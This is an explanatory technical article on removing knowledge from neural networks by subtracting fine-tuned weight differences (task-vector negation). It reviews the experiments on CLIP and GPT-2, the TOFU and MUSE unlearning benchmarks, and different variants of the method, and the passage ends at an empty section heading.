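# Removing knowledge from a model by subtracting a fine-tuned weight difference

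## Background: fine-tuning, weight differences and what it means to remove knowledge

Task-vector negation is a method for removing knowledge from a neural network by changing its weights (its internal numbers). An engineer fine-tunes a copy of the network on the unwanted material, calculates how much each weight changed, and subtracts those changes from the original network's weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, along with other operations on the same kind of difference.

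The method is a form of machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as though it had never learned something. Much of the demand comes from law. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, cites the right to erasure in Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation and the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Developers may also want unlearning for safety, for example to keep a model from helping someone make a weapon. Retraining the model without the material in question would settle most of these cases, but retraining a large model is too expensive to do on request.

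### Weights, loss and the task vector

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the adjustable constants in that arithmetic. A mid-sized language model has several billion of them. The weights aren't labeled by topic, so nobody can remove a model's knowledge of Harry Potter simply by opening the file and deleting the relevant weights.

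Training sets the weights by repeated correction. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss is a number for how badly those probabilities fit the text that actually came next. For a dataset $D$ the usual loss is the average negative log-probability of its sequences,

$$L(D;\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} \log p(s;\theta),$$

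where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. If the right token gets a probability of one half, it adds about 0.69 to the loss; at one in a hundred it adds 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the opposite way, then repeats this over many batches of data.

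Fine-tuning takes a model that has already been through long general training (pre-training) and trains it further on a small, specific dataset. It can work quickly. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on facts about invented writers. Five passes over the data raised the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98, out of a maximum of 1.

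The task vector $\tau$ is the record of what such a run changed. Ilharco and colleagues define it as the entry-by-entry difference between the weights after and before fine-tuning, $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$. If one weight went from 0.412 to 0.415, its entry in the task vector is 0.003. The vector has exactly as many entries as the model has weights, so anyone can add it to a model of the same architecture or subtract it. Negation is the subtraction:

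$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda\tau.$$

$\theta$ is the original model, which holds the unwanted knowledge, and the scaling coefficient $\lambda$ sets the size of the edit. In the example, fine-tuning raised a weight of 0.412 by 0.003, so with $\lambda = 1$ the edit lowers the original weight by the same amount, to 0.409. The fine-tuning can start from the original model or from an earlier checkpoint $\theta_0$ that predates the unwanted data, if one exists.

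Editing billions of numbers may well damage the model's other abilities, so Ilharco and colleagues also measured performance on a control task unrelated to the target. For image models they used ImageNet, a standard test of recognising everyday objects. For text models they used perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which is calculated from the loss, with lower scores being better.

### Forget set, retain set and the retrained model

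Most later work on language models describes the problem in terms of data. The forget set is the part of the training data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the rest. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) use this set-up in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, where a task vector made from the forget set is called a forget vector. The standard of success is a model retrained on the retain set alone. Ren and colleagues frame this as the optimisation problem of finding the model whose output probabilities are as close as possible to those of the retrained model.

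Repeating pre-training takes too much compute, so researchers make retraining a practical standard by adding the knowledge themselves. They take a pre-trained model that was not trained on the texts in question and fine-tune two copies, one on all the data and one on the retain set only. The first serves as the original model and the second as the retrained model, and neither run takes much compute. This setup is less realistic, because a fact learned in a short fine-tuning run may be stored in the weights quite differently from one that appeared thousands of times in pre-training. Removing the first kind of fact is therefore only weak evidence that a method can remove the second.

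### What "knowledge" refers to

The literature uses the one word for at least three targets, and much confusion about whether unlearning works comes from moving between them.

The target of removal can be an ability or a behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues tried to remove skills such as reading digits and recognising traffic signs, as well as the tendency to produce toxic text. In these cases there is no list of training records to delete. The image models had gained some skill at the target tasks during general pre-training, and the fine-tuning data was used only to identify the direction in weight space associated with each ability. Removal succeeds if accuracy on the target task falls, or the model produces fewer toxic outputs, while performance on the control task is preserved.

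Another target for removal is a concept or a body of facts. For image classifiers this is often a class of images, while for language models it is something finer-grained, such as a fact or an entity (*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, 2025). The target can also be a hazardous field. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests for this knowledge with questions on areas such as biology and cybersecurity, which serve as a proxy for dangerous expertise. It does not matter here which document the model learned from, so *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) defines the forget set for a generative model by what the model outputs. Whatever the prompt, the unwanted answer should not appear, even if the training data never contained it.

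The remaining target is the influence of particular training documents. Suppose a hospital trains a model to diagnose a disease using patients' files, and one patient withdraws. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show that stopping the model from reciting the file is not enough. If an outsider can still work out that the file was in the training data, they learn that the patient had the disease.

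Evidence about one of these does not automatically transfer to the others. Abilities and facts, for example, differ in what counts as successful removal. A test of digit reading averages over thousands of images, and a large fall in accuracy counts as success even if some skill survives, whereas one correct answer about a private address is a failure. They also differ in how similar the removed knowledge is to what the model should keep. ImageNet has little in common with handwritten digits, but the facts that a model should lose about one author have the same form as facts about other authors that it learned in the same run. When Maini and colleagues used one of the optimisation methods described below to remove 5 percent of their invented authors, performance fell sharply on the remaining invented authors, fell less on real authors and hardly changed on general knowledge, so a distant control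 task would have missed most of the damage.

Removing facts from a model is different from removing the influence of particular training records, and a method can do either without the other. In the news experiments of Lee and colleagues, one method reduced recitation and question answering on the forget set to zero but left a statistical trace of which articles the model had trained on. Zero was also too low, because a model retrained without the articles still scored 33.1 out of 100 on questions about them, compared with 63.9 for the original model. Some answers can be guessed, and others overlap in wording by chance. Conversely, if a dangerous procedure appears in forty papers and a developer perfectly removes the influence of one, the model can still explain the procedure.

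Ren and colleagues make a further distinction, independent of those above, between removal, where the information leaves the weights, and suppression, where it stays but no longer reaches the output. They suggest that data protection law may require removal, while a filter for harmful knowledge may need only suppression. They classify task arithmetic by its aim, placing it among methods intended to remove information, but they are openly sceptical about whether the gradient-based methods in that category do so.

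### The rival methods

Task-vector negation fine-tunes a model on the forget set by minimising an ordinary loss, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model. Optimisation-based unlearning trains the original model directly on a loss that decreases as the model forgets that data.

Gradient ascent, the crudest version, takes training steps that increase the loss on the forget set. That loss has no upper limit, so the steps can continue until the model produces gibberish. Gradient difference adds a term that lowers the loss on the retain set.

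*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) (NPO) adapts a technique for training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and keeps only the rejected ones. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{p(y\mid x;\theta')}{p(y\mid x;\theta)}\right)\right],$$

where $\theta'$ is the model during unlearning, $\theta$ is the fixed original, the average runs over questions $x$ and answers $y$ in the forget set, $\sigma$ is the function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. Once the probability of an unwanted answer has dropped far below its original value, this loss flattens out near zero and the push to forget fades, which is the brake that gradient ascent lacks.

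*SalUn* (2023), a method for image classifiers and image generators, uses gradients to find the weights that matter most for the forget set, then retrains only those weights on relabelled examples. Li and colleagues proposed representation misdirection (RMU) together with their hazardous-knowledge test. It pushes the model's intermediate activations (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next) towards a fixed random vector for forget-set text and keeps them near their original values for retain-set text. Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression.

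### TOFU

Work on removing knowledge from language models mostly uses two tests. TOFU, by Maini and colleagues, consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs written by GPT-4 about 200 fictional authors, with twenty pairs for each. The authors are fictional so that a model can learn about them only through fine-tuning. An earlier, looser prompt produced authors born mostly in the 1970s, whose book titles often used "echoes" and "whispers", so the final version specifies details such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations in advance. The task is to forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the data, which is 2, 10 or 20 authors.

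Both of TOFU's main scores use the truth ratio. For each question, Maini and colleagues take a paraphrase of the correct answer and five false answers in the same template, such as one that replaces historical fiction with romance. They divide the average probability of the false answers by the probability of the paraphrased correct answer, after adjusting for length. A model that has learned the fact gives a low ratio. The paraphrase matters because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data, and a method could make that wording less likely without removing the fact.

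*Forget quality* compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with those of the retrained model. The score is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A high score is good because it means the test detects no difference between the two models. Many papers report the logarithm of the score, for which 0 is the best possible value and large negative numbers are bad. The score drops if the model still holds the facts, or if the edit has gone too far and made the true answers abnormally unlikely.

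A p-value depends on sample size, though, so forget quality is hard to compare across tasks. Cai and colleagues report that Llama-3.2 1B, before any unlearning, has a log forget quality of about −2.2 on the 1 percent task and −11.8 on the 5 percent task. The 1 percent task is the smallest, with only 40 questions, so a seemingly good score on it may just mean that there are too few questions to reveal a difference.

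*Model utility* measures how well the model keeps the knowledge it is meant to retain, and higher is better. Maini and colleagues test the model on the retained fictional authors, real authors and general world facts, using three measures for each: the probability of the correct answer, the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and a rescaled truth ratio. Utility is the harmonic mean of the nine scores, so one very low score reduces it sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31.

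Later papers often add *extraction strength*, which measures how little of an answer a model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer and then reproduces the other 15, its extraction strength is about 0.75. Unlearning should make this score low on the forget set while keeping it high on the retain set.

### MUSE

TOFU's texts are short and artificial, while MUSE uses longer, real ones. Its News half uses BBC articles from after August 2023, with 0.8 million tokens to forget and a separate set of articles to retain. In the Books half, the forget set is the Harry Potter series and the retain set is a fan-written encyclopedia about it. The model must therefore forget the novels but keep general knowledge of their world, which is an awkward and realistic demand.

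Three of the six criteria in MUSE represent what a data owner would want. The first two are that the model should not continue passages from the forget set verbatim and should not answer questions about their content. Lower scores are better on both, though the retrained model's score is a more sensible target than zero. The third is privacy leakage, which Lee and colleagues measure by *membership inference*, an attack that tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The attack usually relies on the loss, which tends to be lower on text the model trained on. Lee and colleagues run the attack on the forget set and on comparable articles that the model never saw, and express the result relative to the same attack on the retrained model.

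A value near zero is good, and they accept anything within 5 percent either way. A strongly negative value means that traces of the training remain. If the value is strongly positive, the loss on the forget set is too high, which also reveals the training, because a text on which a model does unusually badly is probably one that somebody asked to have deleted.

The other three criteria matter to whoever runs the model. Utility preservation is measured by question answering on the retain set, where higher is better. For scalability, Lee and colleagues enlarge the forget set in steps up to 3.3 million tokens and measure how fast utility falls. For sustainability, they split that larger set into four parts and unlearn them one after another, as a company would have to if deletion requests kept arriving.

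## The subtraction procedure and the experiments that introduced it

Ilharco and colleagues build the edited model in four steps, and they start the fine-tuning from the original model itself.

1. Copy the original model $\theta$ and fine-tune the copy on examples of the target, using the ordinary loss. The result, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, is better than the original at the very thing to be removed.
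2. Subtract the original weights from the new ones to get the task vector, $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta$.
3. Build $\theta - \lambda\tau$ for a range of values of $\lambda$ and test each version on held-out data, meaning data that played no part in the fine-tuning. Choose the largest $\lambda$ that keeps performance on the control task above a preset limit.
4. Output $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda\tau$.

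Putting the second step into the fourth gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta) = (1+\lambda)\,\theta - \lambda\,\theta_{\text{ft}}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the edited weights are $2\theta - \theta_{\text{ft}}$. The edited model lies on the straight line through the original and the fine-tuned copy, as far from the original as the copy is but on the opposite side. Ilharco and colleagues call this extrapolation. The fine-tuned copy is no longer needed once it has set the direction of that line.

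### Cost

The only training is the fine-tuning run, which lasted 2,000 steps of 128 images each for the image models described below. The subtraction passes over the weights once and needs no gradients. The edited model has the same size and structure as the original, so it takes no extra compute to run. The training uses no retain set, and the control data serve only to choose $\lambda$. Trying another $\lambda$ requires repeating the subtraction and the test, but not the training.

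Subtraction takes more compute in practice, because the result depends on how the fine-tuning went. Kim, Han and Choe (2024), in *NegMerge*, fine-tuned many copies of one image model with different settings and found that accuracy on the target after subtraction varied by up to 15 percentage points. An engineer who wants a good edit therefore trains several copies and tunes $\lambda$ for each. Kim and colleagues put the normal range at 10 to 30 copies, with about 20 values of $\lambda$ per copy, or up to 30 training runs and about 600 evaluations.

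Ilharco and colleagues tested two of these settings, the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the length of training, but only when adding two task vectors to one model to give it two skills. Higher learning rates hurt the combined model more than either fine-tuned model on its own. Training length mattered little after the first few hundred steps, when the combined model's accuracy levelled off. The task vector also turned towards its final direction early in the run. If the same is true of subtraction, most of the fine-tuning run is unnecessary, but they did not test that.

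### What has to match

Subtraction needs two models of the same architecture, so the fine-tuning must not add any weights. A common way to adapt an image classifier is to attach a new output layer for the new classes, but the original model has no matching layer. Ilharco and colleagues therefore used models that need no new layer. Their image model was OpenAI's CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP can classify pictures into any set of classes by comparing each picture with the class names. The researchers kept the weights derived from those names fixed during fine-tuning.

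The fine-tuned copy and the model to be edited must share a starting checkpoint as well as having matching shapes. All the experiments of Ilharco and colleagues met this condition. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) broke it by adding weight changes from one CLIP-type model, unaltered, to another with the same architecture but different pre-training. Average accuracy on the two tasks that the changes should have taught stayed where it was, at about 56.7 and 56.0 percent. When they added weight changes to the model that had produced them, accuracy on the two tasks rose by about 20 points each. This experiment also tested addition, but the reason for the failure applies equally to subtraction. The millionth weight in one model has no particular relation to the millionth weight in another trained separately. A developer can therefore reuse someone else's task vector only if both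 started from the same published model.

### Eight image tasks

Ilharco and colleagues presented their experiments at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2023. For images, they used three versions of CLIP, the largest being ViT-L/14, and eight target tasks: recognising car models (Cars), textures (DTD), traffic signs (GTSRB), handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), types of scene (SUN397), and land use in satellite images (EuroSAT and RESISC45). For each task, they made a task vector, subtracted it from the original model, and measured the resulting model's accuracy on that task and on ImageNet, the control.

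They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the highest one that preserved at least 95 percent of the model's original ImageNet accuracy. The table gives their results for the smaller ViT-B/32 and for ViT-L/14, as percentages averaged over the eight tasks.

| Edit | ViT-B/32, target | ViT-B/32, ImageNet | ViT-L/14, target | ViT-L/14, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.3 | 63.4 | 64.8 | 75.5 |
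| Fine-tuning on the target | 90.2 | 48.2 | 94.0 | 72.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.7 | 0.25 | 3.9 | 16.3 |
| Random vector | 45.7 | 61.5 | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Negation | 24.0 | 60.9 | 19.0 | 72.9 |

On ViT-L/14, negation lowered accuracy on the targets from 64.8 to 19.0 percent and accuracy on ImageNet from 75.5 to 72.9 percent. The rule for choosing $\lambda$ would have rejected a much larger loss on ImageNet, so the experiment measured how far accuracy on the targets falls within a fixed limit on that loss. It fell 45.8 points, which is a large drop for a loss of 2.6 points on ImageNet.

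Kim and colleagues reproduced the result with their own fine-tuned copies. Their best single task vectors lowered average target accuracy to 23.6 percent on ViT-B/32 and 19.2 percent on ViT-L/14, close to the published 24.0 and 19.0. Researchers still use the same test. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports a training penalty that lowers target accuracy on ViT-L/14 by about another 10 points, again with ImageNet as the control.

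Measuring only one control task can leave damage to others undetected, however. Park and Cho subtracted task vectors for the same eight tasks from CLIP-type models and measured accuracy on two control tasks. Average accuracy fell by 30.1 points on the targets, about 1.6 on ImageNet, and 13.4 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of a hundred kinds of object. They restricted the fine-tuning to a low-rank weight change and fixed $\lambda$ at 1, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, the average edit kept nearly 98 percent of the model's ImageNet accuracy and would have passed the 95 percent rule despite the damage to CIFAR-100. Ilharco and colleagues used ImageNet both to choose $\lambda$ and to measure harm, so their results don't show how much their edits reduced accuracy on other non-target tasks.

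### What the baselines tested

The random vector tests whether any large enough change to the weights ruins narrow skills before general ones, which would make the fine-tuning unnecessary. For each layer, Ilharco and colleagues drew random numbers and scaled them to match the overall magnitude of the task vector in that layer. They then applied the random vector in the same way as a task vector.

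The direction of the edit clearly matters. On ViT-L/14, both edits left accuracy on ImageNet, the control, at 72.9 percent, but the task vector lowered target accuracy by 45.8 points and the random vector lowered it by 3.9. As $\lambda$ increases, the task vector initially lowers target accuracy faster than control accuracy, so there is a range of $\lambda$ in which the model has lost most of the target skill and little else. The random vector has no such range because it lowers both accuracies at about the same rate.

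To test whether they needed to fine-tune a better model first, Ilharco and colleagues also tried training the model directly to be worse, using gradient ascent. They kept the same fine-tuning settings but reversed the sign of the loss. This removed the target skills but also nearly all of the models' other abilities. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 16.3 percent for ViT-L/14 and 0.25 percent for ViT-B/32, the latter hardly better than guessing among a thousand classes.

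As a comparison of methods this was lopsided. The gradient-ascent run had no term to protect other abilities, and it used the training schedule of an ordinary fine-tuning run. Negation, meanwhile, had its step size tuned on the control task. In an appendix, Ilharco and colleagues gave gradient ascent the same freedom. They took the model that gradient ascent had wrecked and moved only part of the way towards it from the original,

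$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{ascent}} - \theta), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

which amounts to adding a scaled-down task vector made by gradient ascent. The resulting models had a better balance of target and control accuracy than negation did.

The appendix result deserves more attention because it qualifies the main text's claim that negation is the most effective of the strategies compared. Negation beats gradient ascent only when ascent's full weight change is applied. Much of negation's apparent advantage came from being able to stop at a chosen point on a straight line, and any method that produces a second set of weights can do the same by interpolating between them and the original weights. Later optimisation-based methods, which limit the updates or include a retention term, are much harder to beat than full-length gradient ascent.

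### Toxic text

For text, Ilharco and colleagues tried to remove the tendency to write toxic passages from three sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They first fine-tuned the model for five passes over comments with toxicity scores above 0.8 in Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments scored from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning, 57 percent of the texts generated by GPT-2 Large were toxic, compared with 4.8 percent for the original. They then subtracted the change in weights from the original model.

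They generated 1,000 texts from each model and scored them for toxicity with Detoxify, an automatic classifier. Every text continued the same opening, a remark about not caring whether "this is controversial", which they chose to provoke more toxic replies. As a control, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, and they used the largest $\lambda$, in steps of 0.1, that kept it within 0.5 points of the original model's.

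| Edit to GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts (%) | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0 | over 10 billion |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Random vector | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Negation | 0.8 | 16.9 |

Negation cut the share of toxic texts from 4.8 to 0.8 percent while perplexity rose from 16.4 to 16.9, the most the rule allowed. The random vector had no measurable effect. Gradient ascent eliminated toxic texts by damaging the model so badly that it assigned almost no probability to ordinary English.

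The obvious baseline for stopping a model from writing abuse is to fine-tune it on non-toxic comments. Ilharco and colleagues did this with GPT-2 Large, using comments with toxicity scores below 0.2. It reduced toxic output, but it left more than twice as many toxic texts as negation did and raised perplexity more. This may be because non-toxic comments also differ from the model's usual output in many ways unrelated to toxicity, such as length and subject, and training on them changes those too. But the toxic comments have the same incidental features, and it isn't obvious why subtracting those should do less harm than adding them.

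These percentages rest on small counts. For GPT-2 Large, 4.8 and 0.8 percent are 48 and 8 texts out of 1,000, a gap unlikely to be luck. The count fell from 43 to 18 for GPT-2 Medium and from 37 to 25 for GPT-2 Small. For the small model, the random vector alone gave 32, so chance could account for much of the effect. Ilharco and colleagues conclude that the method works better on larger models, as it did for images. They also tested 25 continuations for each prompt in RealToxicityPrompts, a public set designed to provoke toxic replies. The trend was the same, but the edited models still had considerable room for improvement on the hardest prompts.

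These results don't show that subtraction can remove a fact, since toxicity is a style of speech. The perplexity control wouldn't detect lost facts either. Perplexity averages over all the words in the test articles, most of which can be predicted from grammar and context, so a model could forget many names and dates while its perplexity stayed within half a point.

### Where the subtraction worked least well

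The averages for the image models hide large differences between tasks. On ViT-L/14, accuracy fell from 76.4 percent to 2.7 on MNIST and from 50.6 to 6.5 on traffic signs. It stayed higher on Cars, falling from 77.8 to 32.0, and the model forgot little of SUN397, where accuracy fell from 68.3 to 50.8.

The edited model's accuracy on MNIST is below chance. The dataset has ten digits in nearly equal numbers, so a model that couldn't tell them apart would be right about 10% of the time. The edited model is right less than 3% of the time, so it must still distinguish many of the digits and then name them wrongly. This suggests that at least part of the ability survived in the weights. Ilharco and colleagues did not try to recover it, for instance by briefly retraining the edited model on a few digits and measuring how quickly its accuracy returned. They didn't try this with the toxic language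 models either, so their results don't show how much the weights retained in either case.

Ilharco and colleagues tested whether overlap with the control, ImageNet, could explain the results on Cars and SUN397. ImageNet contains vehicles and buildings, so an edit that removed either would lower ImageNet accuracy, and the rule would then force a small $\lambda$. They dropped all wheeled vehicles from ImageNet for the Cars test, and all structures and geological formations for the SUN397 test, but this made little difference. Accuracy after the edit stayed at 32.0 percent on Cars and went from 50.8 to 48.1 percent on SUN397.

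They found that the accuracy a task gained from fine-tuning was a better predictor of how much it lost when they subtracted the vector. Tasks that gained more tended to lose more. On ViT-L/14, SUN397 gained only 14 points from fine-tuning and lost 17 from subtraction, while EuroSAT gained 39 and lost 53. The relationship is loose, since MNIST gained 23 and lost 74, but the proposed reason is sensible. If fine-tuning barely improves the model, the weight change contains little information about the task, so the reverse change also contains little information about how to make the model worse at it.

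Two further image tasks fit this pattern: reading text in pictures and recognising faces. Reading text could expose personal information in photographs. Ilharco and colleagues took scenes from SUN397, wrote the name of a different scene across each one, and fine-tuned CLIP to give the written words and ignore the background. Subtracting the resulting vector greatly reduced reading accuracy with little change on ImageNet, especially in the larger models. For face recognition, they used close to a million pictures of about a thousand celebrities. Subtraction also reduced accuracy on this task, but much less effectively, and fine-tuning had improved it only slightly to begin with.

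Ilharco and colleagues say that negation is less effective at removing a behaviour the model already shows strongly. In that case, they recommend adding the gradient-ascent vector from their appendix instead. This is a weakness in an unlearning method because people usually ask for removal when the model knows the material well. A language model that can already recite a novel has little to learn from it, so fine-tuning it on the novel again may produce a task vector with very little to subtract.

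## Which weights the fine-tuning starts from, and what data it uses

When a model can already recite a novel, an engineer can also take an earlier checkpoint that has never seen the novel, fine-tune it on the text, and subtract the resulting weight change from the current model. Researchers call this negation too, a name they use for at least three calculations, but it produces a different model.

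### Three edits under one name

*Continued fine-tuning* trains the original model $\theta$ further on the forget set to get $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, then subtracts $\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta$ from $\theta$. *Separate fine-tuning* trains the earlier checkpoint $\theta_0$ on the forget set alone to get $\theta_{\text{fgt}}$, then subtracts $\theta_{\text{fgt}} - \theta_0$ from $\theta$. *Reversal* subtracts the whole change that turned $\theta_0$ into $\theta$.

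Suppose one weight is 0.400 in the earlier checkpoint and 0.412 in the original model. Continued fine-tuning raises it from 0.412 to 0.413, while separate fine-tuning raises it from 0.400 to 0.409. With $\lambda = 1$, the three edits give three different values.

| Edit | Edited weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continued fine-tuning | $\theta - \lambda(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta)$ | 0.411 |
| Separate fine-tuning | $\theta - \lambda(\theta_{\text{fgt}} - \theta_0)$ | 0.403 |
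| Reversal | $\theta - \lambda(\theta - \theta_0)$ | 0.400 |

Ilharco and colleagues edited pre-trained models that nobody had fine-tuned on the target, so $\theta$ and $\theta_0$ were the same weights and the first two edits were identical. The two edits differ when the original model has itself been fine-tuned on the unwanted data, as in the standard set-ups of TOFU and MUSE.

Reversal with $\lambda = 1$ restores the earlier checkpoint. Anyone who has that checkpoint can load it directly, and will lose everything else the model learned in the same run. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, define negation this way. They prove that, for a wide enough network and with high probability, the negated model has a larger expected error on the task than the fine-tuned one. Since their negated model is the pre-trained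 model, the result shows only that fine-tuning reduced the expected error. The proof doesn't cover the case of Ilharco and colleagues, who pushed models well below their pre-trained accuracy. Starting from the fine-tuned weights, it takes a coefficient of 2 to reach the weights that a coefficient of 1 reaches from the pre-trained model, since $\theta_{\text{ft}} - 2(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}) = 2\theta_{\text{pre}} - \theta_{\text{ft}}$. A value of $\lambda$ is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also states which weights it subtracts from.

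### When the model has already memorised the text

Lee and colleagues used continued fine-tuning when they tested task vectors on MUSE. They made each original model by fine-tuning a model with seven billion weights on the benchmark's texts, with five passes over the data for News. They then trained a copy on the forget set alone for ten more passes, at the same learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and with 32 examples per step. Subtracting the resulting weight change from the original model had almost no effect.

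| Model | Recitation | Forget-set questions | Privacy leakage | Retain-set questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| News, retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| News, negation | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| Books, original | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Books, retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| Books, negation | 99.7 | 52.4 | −57.5 | 64.7 |

The only sizeable drop on the forget set is from 59.4 to 52.4 on questions about the books, and the 95 percent confidence intervals of those two scores overlap. The paper's introduction lists task vectors among the methods that are "especially effective" at removing memorised text and says that they sharply reduce the model's utility, but the paper's results show neither effect.

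The usual explanation is that the model had little left to learn. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is $p - 1$. Its magnitude is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so further training on a memorised book produces very small gradients. The weights may still move fairly far, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale each step by the size of recent gradients, but the movement then depends more on incidental factors such as the order of the examples. The resulting task vector is either small or points in a poor direction.

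This fits Books, where the original model recited the text almost perfectly, but it fits News less well. The original model scored only 58.4 on reciting the News articles, so the copy still had much to learn from ten more passes, and subtracting what it learned should have had some effect.

Another result in the same paper suggests that the copies had in fact changed in a useful way. Lee and colleagues reused their training recipe for a method called Who's Harry Potter, which does the subtraction on output probabilities and leaves the weights alone:

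$$p_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid x) = p(\cdot \mid x;\theta) - \alpha\,\big[\,p(\cdot \mid x;\theta_{\text{ft}}) - p(\cdot \mid x;\theta)\,\big].$$

This cut recitation from 58.4 to 19.7 on News and from 99.8 to 18.0 on Books. However, the score on retain-set questions fell by about half on News, and the model could still answer most questions about the books. Still, the copies clearly held information about the forget set that the weight subtraction failed to use. The selected $\alpha$ was 4 for News and 256 for Books, as one would expect if the extra training had changed the outputs much less on the text the model had already memorized.

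It is unclear how much of the weight difference was subtracted. The paper's formula has no coefficient, but its appendix gives a selected value of 512 for task vectors on both datasets. Multiplying the weight change from ten passes of training by 512 should ruin a model, yet these models hardly differed from the originals. Either the vectors were extremely small or they were not multiplied by 512.

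Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, repeated the comparison and concluded that the task vector "fails completely" on both datasets. Recitation of the books fell only from 99.7 to 98.9. Recitation of the news articles rose from 56.3 to 66.7, although subtracting extra training on those articles should have reduced it if it had any effect. They followed the benchmark's own implementation, so any fault in it would have affected their results too. The two sets of results are good evidence that this implementation doesn't work, but they don't show that continued fine-tuning fails in general. Ilharco and colleagues also trained from the original weights, and their edits worked best on tasks where the model had room to improve.

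### Starting from an earlier checkpoint

Separate fine-tuning avoids the problem of memorised text because $\theta_0$ has not yet learned any of it. Cai and colleagues chose it for this year's work on per-parameter task arithmetic because, they argue, it gives a purer record of the forget set. Suppose, as an idealisation, that training on the forget set always changes the weights by $\tau_f$, training on the retain set always changes them by $\tau_r$, and training on both changes them by the sum. Then the original model is $\theta_0 + \tau_f + \tau_r$, and subtracting $\tau_f$ leaves $\theta_0 + \tau_r$, which is exactly the retrained model.

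In practice the two changes overlap. If writing about any author, in either set, requires one weight to rise by 0.005, both the joint run and a run on the forget set alone will make that change. The subtraction then cancels it completely, and the model loses something it needed for the retained authors. Cai and colleagues call this over-forgetting. For the task of forgetting 1 percent of TOFU, they looked at the 30 weights that the subtraction would raise the most. For most of them, this was the direction that increases the loss on the retain set. Thirty weights are a tiny sample of a language model, but they are among those that the edit changes most.

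A smaller $\lambda$ limits this damage but also weakens the forgetting. Cai and colleagues instead scale each entry of the vector separately, according to how much it matters to each set.

### Knowledge learned in pre-training

Separate fine-tuning needs a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the unwanted data. Researchers have such a checkpoint in TOFU and MUSE, but a well-known fact may appear throughout the pre-training data. Even a developer who saved intermediate checkpoints would then be unlikely to find a capable one that lacked the fact. The remaining option is to continue fine-tuning from the finished model, for which the developer must find suitable training data.

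If the target is a particular book, its owner can supply the text. In *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) used ten books from Project Gutenberg, including *Pride and Prejudice*. They trained two recent language models for one pass over the books, treated the resulting models as the originals, and then used continued fine-tuning to unlearn the books one after another. Such famous novels were almost certainly in the pre-training data already. Reversing only the extra pass would leave whatever the models had learned about the books before it, whereas further training from the current weights can at least give a direction that reflects what they learned in both stages.

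If the target is a whole field or a kind of behaviour, nobody can collect everything the model learned it from. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses stand-in data, made up of harmful questions and answers that need not have appeared in the model's training. With plain negation, the share of harmful answers from OPT-2.7B, a language model from Meta, fell from 54 to 29.5 percent on questions used in the fine-tuning and from 58 to 23.5 percent on harmful questions left out of it. The fine-tuned copy had evidently learned something more general than the specific answers in the stand-in data.

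### How long to train the copy

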